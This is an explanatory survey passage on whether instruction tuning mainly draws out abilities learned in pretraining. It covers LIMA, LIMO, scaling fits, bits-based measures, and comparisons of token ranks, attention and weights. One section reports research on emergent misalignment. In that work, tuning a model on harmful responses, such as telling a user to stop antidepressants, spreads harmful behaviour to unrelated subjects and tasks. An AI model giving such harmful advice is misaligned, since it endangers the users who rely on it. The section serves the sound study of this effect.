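On MATH-500, tuning seemed to help small models a great deal and large ones very little. Llama3-3B's score rose from 29.0 to 67.2 per cent, and Kimi-K2's from 93.8 to 94.2. But the differences depend partly on the grading program. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with one grader and 0.8 points below with another. Munjal and colleagues checked some cases by hand and found that one grader had rejected a correct fraction because of how the model had typeset it. Both had rejected the answer "C" where the key had the same letter in brackets.

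Altered problems can test whether a model has learned a method or a template. Math-Perturb Hard changes competition problems so that they look much the same but the original solution no longer works. A model that has only memorised which solution goes with which wording should fail on them. Munjal and colleagues report results for four tuned models, and all four did worse on the altered problems. Kimi-K2's score fell from 94.2 to 76.3 per cent, and Llama3-70B's from 59.8 to 22.2.

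Munjal and colleagues take these drops to mean that the gains from tuning are brittle. However, they report no scores for base models on the altered problems, so it is unclear whether tuning contributed to the drops. Problems that need a different method may also be harder. The size of the drop again depends on the grader. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points with one and 16 with the other. Testing base models on both the original and altered problems would show whether the tuned models' advantage survives the changes, as domain understanding requires.

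### Harmful habits that cross subjects

Tuning on a narrow set of harmful responses, such as bad medical advice, can also make a model behave harmfully on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers had mostly studied how this behavior spreads from one subject to another. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) also varied the type of request in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

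They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). For each of the 12 combinations, they tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 4,100 harmful responses and tested it on all 12. In one example of harmful advice, the assistant tells a user who feels better that they can simply stop taking their antidepressants. A harmful summary might leave out the warnings in the original passage. A response counted as harmful only if it was also coherent.

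The harm spread easily between subjects and less easily between tasks. A model tuned on harmful medical tutoring also tended to give harmful tutoring about finance or sport, but was less likely to write harmful critiques. Advice and tutoring, however, transferred strongly to each other, perhaps because both can tell the user directly what to do. In a related experiment, a model that learned from another model trained on harmful medical tutoring gave harmful responses to 75 per cent of requests for medical advice and 45 per cent of requests for financial tutoring. Here a change of subject reduced the harm more than a change of task, so the similarity between two tasks matters more than whether they are labelled as different.

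The model seems to have learned a way of carrying out a kind of request, rather than only the content of the harmful responses. The spread across subjects is hard to explain by content alone, because false claims about antidepressants don't help answer a question about shares. Specialist datasets meant to teach a field are different, because their subject matter is itself supposed to help.

Prompts also differ in how much opportunity they give for a harmful response. A question about a risky investment leaves more room for a plausible bad answer than a request to summarise a passage about maths. Askin and colleagues found more harmful responses to prompts that a language model had rated as giving more opportunity for harm. Some tasks may therefore produce few harmful responses whatever the tuning data.

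To control such differences, Askin and colleagues built an artificial version. Each prompt describes a path through a series of steps, and each task has two valid answers, labelled "aligned" and "misaligned", though neither is harmful in itself. In one task, for a path through steps 4, 25 and 46, the aligned answer is the last step and the misaligned answer is the first. A domain is a set of steps with its own rules for which can follow which. The researchers pretrained a small model on both kinds of answer, tuned it to give only aligned ones, and then tuned it for ten training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

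After this brief training, the share of misaligned answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, it rose by about zero to 78 points, with the largest increases on tasks with similar rules for picking the answer.

In the artificial version, the model had learned the misaligned answers in pretraining, and ten steps with 16 examples each were enough to bring them back. Tuning therefore brought out an existing behaviour, but much more in some tasks than in others. This means that uneven transfer is not in itself evidence that tuning taught the model something new.

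The share of misaligned answers in pretraining also mattered. When it rose from 32.5 to 100 per cent in a second artificial dataset, the spread to other domains rose from about 7 to 15 per cent for the hardest task but stayed between 15 and 18 per cent for the easiest. These figures don't cover a behaviour that was absent from pretraining, which would better test what tuning can teach.

Undoing the harm depended much less on which data was used. When Askin and colleagues tuned the harmful natural-language models on good responses, data from almost any combination of subject and task reduced the rate of harmful responses to nearly zero. They suggest that similar asymmetries in their experiments may arise because the models had extensive safety training before the harmful tuning. If so, the good responses only had to restore behaviour the models had already learned, so the choice of examples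 mattered little.

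## How much tuning data a task needs

In the artificial experiment by Askin and colleagues, ten training steps brought back answers that the model had learned in pretraining. Many researchers work backwards from the effect of tuning, inferring that if a little data changes a model's behaviour a great deal, the model probably had the ability already. A thousand examples can't contain everything a good chat assistant knows, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining.

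This argument works better for broad abilities than for narrow ones. If a model tuned on 1,000 examples can discuss thousands of subjects that the examples don't mention, it didn't learn those subjects from tuning. But a few examples can teach a short rule. Someone who has never seen a cipher can learn from two or three examples to shift every letter three places along the alphabet. So to judge whether tuning taught an ability, we need to compare the size of the dataset with the complexity of the ability.

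### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. They tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

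Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models as of April 2023. They judged LIMA's response better or equally good in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of LLaMA-65B tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7B model on increasing amounts of Stack Exchange data and found that a 16-fold increase did not improve its helpfulness, as rated by ChatGPT. Filtering the data for quality and style, while keeping the number of examples at 2,000, raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

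Conversation needed even fewer examples. The original training data had only single requests and responses, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and tuned the model again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty conversations seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch to keep track of what someone said earlier, so pretraining probably supplied most of that ability.

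However, these tests mainly measure how much people like a response. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that LIMA's results include no benchmark tests and argues that a small set of examples is not enough. Raters may also reward qualities that have little to do with knowledge. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing the 1,000 examples with the longest responses could consistently beat more careful selection, including LIMA's.

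### Eight hundred maths problems

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. They tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 difficult problems with long, carefully checked solutions, and compared the result with copies tuned on two much larger datasets. The scores are percentages.

| Tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Average of ten tests |
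|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 | 72.8 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that a few well-made demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in fields that pretraining has covered thoroughly. As evidence for the role of pretraining, they report that an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, reached only 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and about 60 per cent on MATH-500 after tuning on the same data. They attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining data. But both models had also been through Alibaba's post-training, which may have improved between versions, and the comparison doesn't include the older model's scores before tuning.

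Because LIMO started from an instruction-tuned model, its result also doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from pretraining and how much from Alibaba's tuning. The model scored 79.4 per cent on MATH-500 before LIMO's training, so the result shows only how little further tuning data it needed.

The dataset is also larger than its 817 examples suggest. Training allowed up to 16,384 tokens per example, so the dataset could contain as many as 13 million tokens, almost 18 times as many as LIMA's thousand examples. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used strong reasoning models to find the hard ones, and used models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write some of the solutions. A developer without those models couldn't easily have produced the same examples.

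The table also doesn't show that more data is worse, because the datasets differ in much more than size. Li, Cao and colleagues also found that training on short textbook-style solutions made a model worse at maths. In LIMO's experiments, content mattered even when the number of examples was fixed. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how well they were organised, explained and checked. Training on the best solutions instead of the worst raised the AIME 2024 score by about 15 points and the MATH-500 score by about 12.

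Memorised test problems could explain some of the gain, but not all of it. Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen model could complete many MATH-500 problems word for word. However, the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a score of 44.6 per cent on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 was released.

### Scores that keep rising

If tuning only selects a style, scores should stop improving once the model has learned the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on maths, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, which require finding one fact in order to look up another. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for each task. They then fitted the scores with a power law:

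$$\text{score} = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$. The table gives Llama-3-8B's scores on the fitted curves, calculated from the published constants.

| Task and tuning data | $b$ | 100 examples (%) | 1,000 examples (%) | Full training set (%) |
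|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 (7,500 examples) |
| Multihop questions (SubQA) | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 (2,700) |
| Coding (StarCoder) | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 40.2 (10,000) |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 63.5 (5,000) |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 (15,000) |

On the maths curve, ten times as much data raises the score by 35 per cent, and the model keeps improving well beyond LIMA's thousand examples. The same increase in data raises the coding score by only about 10 per cent. Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage in moving from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, but they tested each model on many subjects, whereas in the maths and coding experiments the training data closely matches the test.

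The formula is only a rough description. Each curve is fitted to a handful of dataset sizes, and the maths curve would pass 100 per cent at about 280,000 examples. For multihop questions, the formula gives a score of 28 per cent at 1,000 examples, but Raghavendra and colleagues measured 36 per cent. That test has only 100 questions, so large chance errors are likely. The upward trend in maths is more secure because it also appeared on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems that the models were less likely to have seen.

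To separate style from reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This supports their view that the later gains don't come only from better formatting. They also report that total mistakes correlate almost perfectly with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 for maths), but this adds little evidence because it compares only the base model and three tuned versions, and the two counts have to move together if nearly every wrong answer contains a reasoning error.

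Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that preference tests like LIMA's are a poor measure of maths ability. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent of the GSM8K test right and the GSM8K copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's judging prompt, it judged the LIMA copy's better in 84.4 per cent of cases and the GSM8K copy's better in 0.24 per cent.

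These results refute the idea that a thousand examples are enough for every task. They are weaker evidence that the additional examples teach anything new, because more practice can also make an existing ability more reliable. In the noisy-instruction study, untuned Llama-3.1 8B, a later version of Llama-3-8B, scored 56.3 per cent on GSM8K with solved examples in the prompt. On the fitted curve, Llama-3-8B needs about 3,400 training examples to reach that score without solved examples in the prompt. Much of the improvement from more tuning data may therefore come from gradually bringing out an ability that a good prompt could bring out immediately.

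Facts are a clearer case. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. One two-step question asked for the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly before and after tuning on the events:

| Starting model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 → 65 | 12 → 37 |
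| First tuned on multihop reasoning | 32 → 81 | 27 → 55 |

The direct questions were also the training prompts, so the left-hand gains are partly memorisation. The two-step questions were new, and the model could use some of the new facts to answer them, which is acquisition. But a hundred facts are too few to contradict the hypothesis that models learn "almost entirely" during pretraining. The second row also shows elicitation. Training on multihop data with no information about these events raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 per cent before the model had seen any of the news, so it must already have been able to recall or guess those answers.

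According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert (2025) makes a similar objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, concluding that the hypothesis is incomplete because performance on many tasks levels off only after a great deal of post-training. He doesn't reject elicitation, however. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, uses a Formula One analogy to explain how post-training can add fast improvements to the slow ones from scaling.

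### Measuring the added information in bits

The number of examples is a crude measure, since one example may be a sentence and another a 16,000-token proof. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring information instead. They describe a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that scores each output. A program $P$ then has the expected score

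$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x, P(x))\big]$$

The complexity of the task at performance level $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that level. A second version lets the program use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}, \qquad C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

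The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks and a fairly high $\delta$, $C(T_\delta)$ is high but $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is low.

Suppose the task is to name the capitals of 200 countries. A program without a model needs a table of 400 names at 64 bits each, plus 1,000 bits of code, for a total of 26,600 bits. With a model, the same amount of code and a 40-bit prompt might get 190 capitals right, for 95 per cent accuracy with 1,040 bits. Correcting the other ten answers takes about 72 bits each, 8 to identify the country and 64 to spell its capital, which brings the total to 1,760. If no shorter programs exist, the model saves almost 25,000 bits. The prompt draws out facts already stored in the model, and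 the corrections supply facts that it lacked or had wrong.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches $\delta$ sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote such programs in Python and left the code of standard libraries out of their length. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and tune the model on them when they run, and others contain trained LoRA weights. The model itself compresses the text stored in the programs, so a token to which it gives probability $q$ takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A token with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07 bits, and one with probability 0.001 takes about 10.

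The researchers tested three models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On IFEval, all three models needed slightly more than ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

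The shortest programs mostly used prompts. If the 4,358-bit program was one of these, 3,704 of its bits were Python code and only about 650 were the compressed prompt. In that case, the untuned model could solve most of the problems when prompted well, and its low starting score is a poor measure of its ability in maths.

### Short programs and existing abilities

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. The definition includes a performance level, $\delta$, so a task can need few bits to reach one score and many more to reach a higher one. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4 per cent on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long as the one that gave 72.2 per cent. Rising scores therefore don't contradict the new version of the hypothesis. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how long a program can be,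 or how low a score, before adaptation stops being superficial, so it is hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

A short program that contains only a prompt shows that the untuned model could do the task under ordinary prompting. A short program that contains training data may not show this, because it changes the weights before the test, and the new weights may produce answers that no practical prompt could have drawn from the old ones. The definition puts no limit on computing time, so a short program could generate millions of practice problems and train the model on them. The program would add little information, but the model might still learn a new procedure.

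Information can also exist in a model's weights without being accessible. For example, the weights might include an encrypted file of answers that a 256-bit key unlocks. A short program containing the key would solve the task, so $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ would be low. But nobody without the key could find that program, and no realistic amount of sampling would produce the answers, so the ability would be outside the model's accessible support under Li and Liu's definition. Real models probably don't contain anything so extreme, but the same distinction applies to LIMO. The measure counts only the length of the final program, not the work of finding 817 good examples among tens of millions of problems.

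The comparison of pretrained and post-trained models is also consistent with both readings. Pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought the models little benefit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training resurfacing what the model learned in pretraining. But a model that had learned something completely new in post-training would also need only a short program afterwards. The developers had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data, as the paper acknowledges. Post-training also raised the best GSM8K score that any tested program achieved with SmolLM3 from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent.

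For pretrained SmolLM3, the paper gives a much larger figure. The model's GSM8K score kept improving until the program reached 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, which is about the size of all the model's weights at 16 bits each. This almost certainly far overestimates the information needed, because a program could instead contain the training data and repeat the tuning. The paper puts the compressed GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits, less than a thousandth as much. The lengths are only upper limits, so a large one may mean that the task needs a lot of information or that nobody has found a shorter program.

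## Measurements of output probabilities and model internals

Test scores and dataset sizes give only indirect evidence of what tuning changed. Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives more direct evidence. Some researchers run both models on the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token, or their activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Others compare the models' weights. In most of these comparisons, the two models are very similar, and many researchers treat this as support for elicitation.

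### Ranking the tuned model's words under the base model

The best-known comparison of output probabilities is in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The tuned model generates a response, always choosing its most probable token. The base model then ranks each of those tokens by probability, given the request and the tuned model's preceding tokens. A token is unshifted if it ranks first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. Ghosh and colleagues later applied the same method to LoRA and full-parameter tuning.

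For example, suppose a user asks for the largest planet and the tuned model writes "Sure! The largest planet is Jupiter." With invented ranks, the analysis might look like this:

| Next token | Rank in the base model | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60 | Shifted |
| ! | 1 | Unshifted |
| The | 2 | Marginal |
| largest | 1 | Unshifted |
| planet | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | 1 | Unshifted |
| Jupiter | 1 | Unshifted |
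| . | 1 | Unshifted |

Six of the eight tokens are unshifted. The base model would almost never have started with "Sure", but given the first six tokens, it too ranks "Jupiter" first.

Lin and colleagues did this for 1,000 requests with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, 77.7 per cent of the tokens were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and 7.8 per cent were shifted. They also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Instruct, and reported a shifted share of 5 to 7 per cent for all three pairs, which doesn't quite match the 7.8 per cent for the first pair. Llama-2's chat version had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the other two tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

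The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "Hello" at the start of a response, "Here" before a list, and "Remember" before a closing reminder. Words used in warnings and refusals, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", also shifted often. In one example, the base model ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first, and did the same for most of the facts about the dog's size. The two models agreed more as the response went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

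Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in the responses comes from the base model, and that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant. To test this, they wrote a fixed prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three example responses in a polite, well-organised style. With this prompt, base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and the chat version of Llama-2-70B on ratings for helpfulness, factuality and four other qualities. But style can raise such ratings, as the comparison of LIMA and GSM8K data showed, and the examples were written in the style that people prefer.

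### How much a few tokens can change

Tuning can have a large effect even when it shifts only a small share of tokens. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take two drugs together, and the base model would start with "Yes" but the tuned model starts with "No". After "No", the base model also predicts a list of dangers, so the rest of the response is unshifted. The analysis would find one shifted token in a hundred, even though tuning had reversed the advice. The method doesn't count the later differences caused by that first token, because it always gives the base model the tuned model's earlier tokens.

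The shifted tokens can also account for most of the difference in probability. In a response of 100 tokens, suppose the base model gives 93 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other seven a probability of 0.05. With natural logarithms, the seven tokens add 21 to the loss and the other 93 add just under 10. So 7 per cent of the tokens account for about two-thirds of the base model's loss on the response.

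Large changes in probability can also leave token ranks unchanged. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and at each step the base model gives the right digit a probability of 0.4, more than any other token. A program that samples from these probabilities gets all ten digits right about once in 10,000 attempts. If tuning raises each probability to 0.99, the program succeeds 90 per cent of the time, yet every digit counts as unshifted because the base model already ranked it first. This would still be elicitation by most definitions, since a program that always picked the base model's top token would have been right before tuning.

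*Nudging* (2024) reports that a base model and its tuned version disagree mostly where the base model is unsure. Positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11 per cent of all positions but over 80 per cent of the shifted ones. The proposed method inserts the tuned model's tokens at such positions and lets the base model write the rest. It relies on a few tokens having a large effect, which is compatible with elicitation because the base model still has to supply the rest of the response.

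However, a base model may spread its probability over many tokens either because a sentence can start in many good ways or because the model hasn't learned the fact that comes next. Inserting a token only sets the style in the first case, but supplies knowledge in the second. So the kind of token inserted matters more than how many are inserted. Lin and colleagues found mostly stylistic tokens in general-purpose chat models, but that may not hold for other training. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, found shifts in tokens of all kinds with full-parameter tuning.

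### Attention to the instruction

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how strongly each word of a prompt influences the response. They defined the importance of prompt word $n$ for response token $y_m$ as

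$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_{m,/n})$$

where $Z_m$ is the prompt and the response so far, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without word $n$. In practice they estimated this from gradients instead of deleting each word.

They then rescaled the scores, dropped the low ones and combined the rest into a density for each prompt word, which is the sum of its scores divided by the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. A word that scores 8 for each of four response tokens gets a density of 2.8, while a word that matters for only one token gets a density of 1. A high density therefore means that a word influences the response throughout. (The paper's text describes the effect of concentrated importance the other way round, but this is what the formula gives.)

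They compared LLaMA-7B with Vicuna, a version tuned on user-shared conversations, on three sets of requests. The table gives the average density of the instruction's words.

| Test set | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, instruction not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

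Instruction words influenced Vicuna's responses more consistently than LLaMA's on all three sets. When Vicuna failed to follow an instruction, their influence was about as consistent as in LLaMA, or less so. The consistency of this influence therefore seems to track whether a model is doing what the user asked. But Wu and colleagues counted an instruction as followed if the response was relevant, even if its facts were wrong, so these results provide little evidence about knowledge.

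They also examined the weights and found that, after tuning, more of the word pairs associated with attention heads involved instruction verbs, especially in the lower and middle layers. In the feed-forward networks, more of the concepts were about tasks such as writing, coding and maths, while the balance between grammar, meaning and other levels of language stayed the same. They describe this as rotating pretrained knowledge towards the tasks users want done.

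The three datasets in the table are test sets, so the agreement between them doesn't show that different tuning data would have the same effect. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) partly addresses this by including both Vicuna and Alpaca, which were tuned on different kinds of data. It compares each model's attention to a sentence with and without an instruction in front. The instruction changed attention in the early layers of LLaMA and both tuned models. In the later layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in Vicuna and Alpaca. A meaningless prefix didn't produce this difference.

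Greater attention to instructions is therefore a plausible shared effect of training on different datasets. It would help a model on almost any test that contains an instruction. But both datasets contained a wide range of requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether training only on poems or recipes would have the same effect.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identifies the 20 attention heads that contribute most when a prompt describes a task, and the 20 that contribute most when it demonstrates the task with examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the two sets share only seven heads, both before and after post-training. In the earlier comparisons, base models with worked examples and tuned models with instructions may therefore have reached similar scores through largely different mechanisms. Post-training did make the mechanisms somewhat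 more similar. The heads for instructions were several layers deeper than those for examples in the base models, but at almost the same depth after post-training.

### Which layers change

Zhao and colleagues looked for the layers where tuning changes a model by comparing the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2 on text from seven benchmarks. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows whether texts with similar internal representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 in the last one.

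The last layers turn the model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token. We would expect a change of style to show up there, but a change in the substance of the answers would have to show up there too. Changes in these layers therefore fit the elicitation account but don't rule out a change in substance.

The most useful layers to train were near the middle, and were not the ones that changed most. Zhao and colleagues tuned OLMo 2 with LoRA in either all layers or only some, keeping the number of trained weights about the same. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 37.5 per cent when they trained only a block of layers just above the middle, compared with 28 per cent when they trained all layers. In the 13B and 32B models, training the best middle block also beat training all layers, by three points. Training only the bottom fifth or the top fifth of the layers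 gave poor results. The 1B model, for example, scored 13.5 per cent when they trained the top fifth, compared with 19 per cent for all layers.

This is stronger evidence that the middle layers matter than the correlation Harada and colleagues found between weight changes and accuracy, because here the researchers chose which layers to train. It is less clear what the middle layers were learning. The 32B model's best score was 32 per cent, lower than the 7B model's 37.5 per cent, which would be strange if the scores mainly measured skill in maths. The answer format or the training settings may have held the larger model back, in which case the experiment may have found the best layers for teaching a format.

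Zhao and colleagues also replaced blocks of layers in a base model with the same layers from its tuned version. In the 13B model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. They suggest that new knowledge from tuning is mainly in the middle layers. These differences are far too small to support that on their own, although they report a similar trend in other models and benchmarks.

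The change increased towards the output in all model sizes and test sets. It is unknown whether this holds across different tuning datasets, because the comparison included only one official tuned version of each base model.

### Features that switch on and off

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared different datasets on the same starting model, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had already been instruction-tuned. Chopra tuned separate copies on textual entailment (MultiNLI), maths problems (GSM8K), refusals of harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calls to software tools. The first three datasets had 2,000 examples each and the last had 50.

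Chopra measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after tuning, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first column of results below compares the activations themselves. The second compares them after a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, has rewritten each one as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 262,144. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as bullet points or Python code. The figures are for layer 22 of 26, where the changes were largest.

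| Tuning data | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra argues that the high similarity of the activations hides a substantial change in meaning. A similarity of 0.96 does hide a substantial change in the activations. If two activations have the same length, the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$ times that length. But the feature scores may exaggerate the change, because the autoencoder sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the activation can remove a feature. Neither column measures how much the model's behaviour changed.

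To find out which features were involved, Chopra identified the main directions in which the activations had moved and pushed the original model's activations along them. For each unusually disruptive direction, Chopra kept the ten features that switched on or off most often and had a language model sort them by topic. At layer 22, features related to code made up 40 per cent of the entailment list and 25 per cent of the maths list, although neither task involves programming. At layer 7, half of the features on the maths list had no apparent connection to the task. Chopra concludes that tuning disturbs unrelated features whatever the objective.

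This looks like a uniform shift inside the model, but the lists are very short. The 40 per cent is four features of ten, and the 25 per cent is five of twenty. We would also need to know how common code features are in the whole dictionary. If a quarter of the features at layer 22 relate to code, a random list of twenty would contain about five.

Refusals seemed to differ from the other tasks, because they produced 30 switched features at layer 7 and only ten at layer 22. Chopra suggests that safety training acts on earlier layers. But the method kept ten features for each unusual direction it found, so the evidence is only that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

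The paper doesn't check whether the four datasets moved the activations in the same direction, which would be the most direct test of a uniform shift. It also reports no test scores, so we can't connect any of these changes to better performance. Performance may not have improved, since *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) observed that tuning an already instruction-tuned model often brings only marginal gains or makes it worse.

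### The direction of the weight changes

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* makes this kind of comparison for weights. It defines a model's tuning vector as the difference between its weights after and before tuning:

$$\mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Tuning barely changed the weights of the models in the study. The cosine similarity between tuned and original weights was between 0.9975 and 0.9999. But the tuning vectors of four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, specialised in general chat, code, maths and medicine, pointed in quite different directions. The medical vector was at right angles to the code and maths vectors. The code and maths vectors overlapped somewhat, and the chat vector overlapped a little with the others.

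As with Harada and colleagues' map of tuned models, closeness to a shared base model is no evidence that different datasets have the same effect. Suppose a base model's weights form an arrow 1,000 units long, and two datasets each move its tip ten units, at right angles to the arrow and to each other. Each tuned model has a similarity of 0.99995 to the base model, even though the two changes have nothing in common.

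The result counts against a uniform change in the weights, but it is limited evidence about instruction tuning. Qwen's developers gave the code and maths models a great deal of specialised pretraining before tuning them, so their vectors include much more than the effect of instruction tuning. Different changes to the weights can also have similar effects on behaviour, so all four models might have learned to answer questions directly, each through a different change.

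The study also tests whether tuning strengthened directions that were already prominent in the base model's weights or added new ones. In the medical version of Llama-3-8B, between 75 and 97 per cent of the change in the attention weights, measured by length, lay along existing directions. In two of the three feed-forward matrices, only about 28 per cent did. The paper concludes that new knowledge enters mainly through these two matrices. But both have many more rows than columns, so the base model's directions can cover only part of the space, and even a random change would look partly new. The score for a random change would help show how much of the difference is due to tuning.

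### What similar internals show about ability

A similarity score for weights or activations doesn't show how much a model's ability changed unless we also know how sensitive its behaviour is to them. If someone reorders the neurons in a feed-forward layer and moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the model computes exactly the same function, even though a number-by-number comparison of the weights would find very little similarity. Small internal changes can also have large effects. For example, a slight increase in the probability of one early token could decide whether the model attempts a problem or refuses.

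The medical study looked for the parts of Llama-3-8B that matter when the model states a fact, by copying activations from one run of the model into another. It found similar regions in the base, general and medical versions. If tuning had built elaborate new machinery for medicine, we would expect some components to do a different job from before, so the similarity suggests that tuning reused most of what was there.

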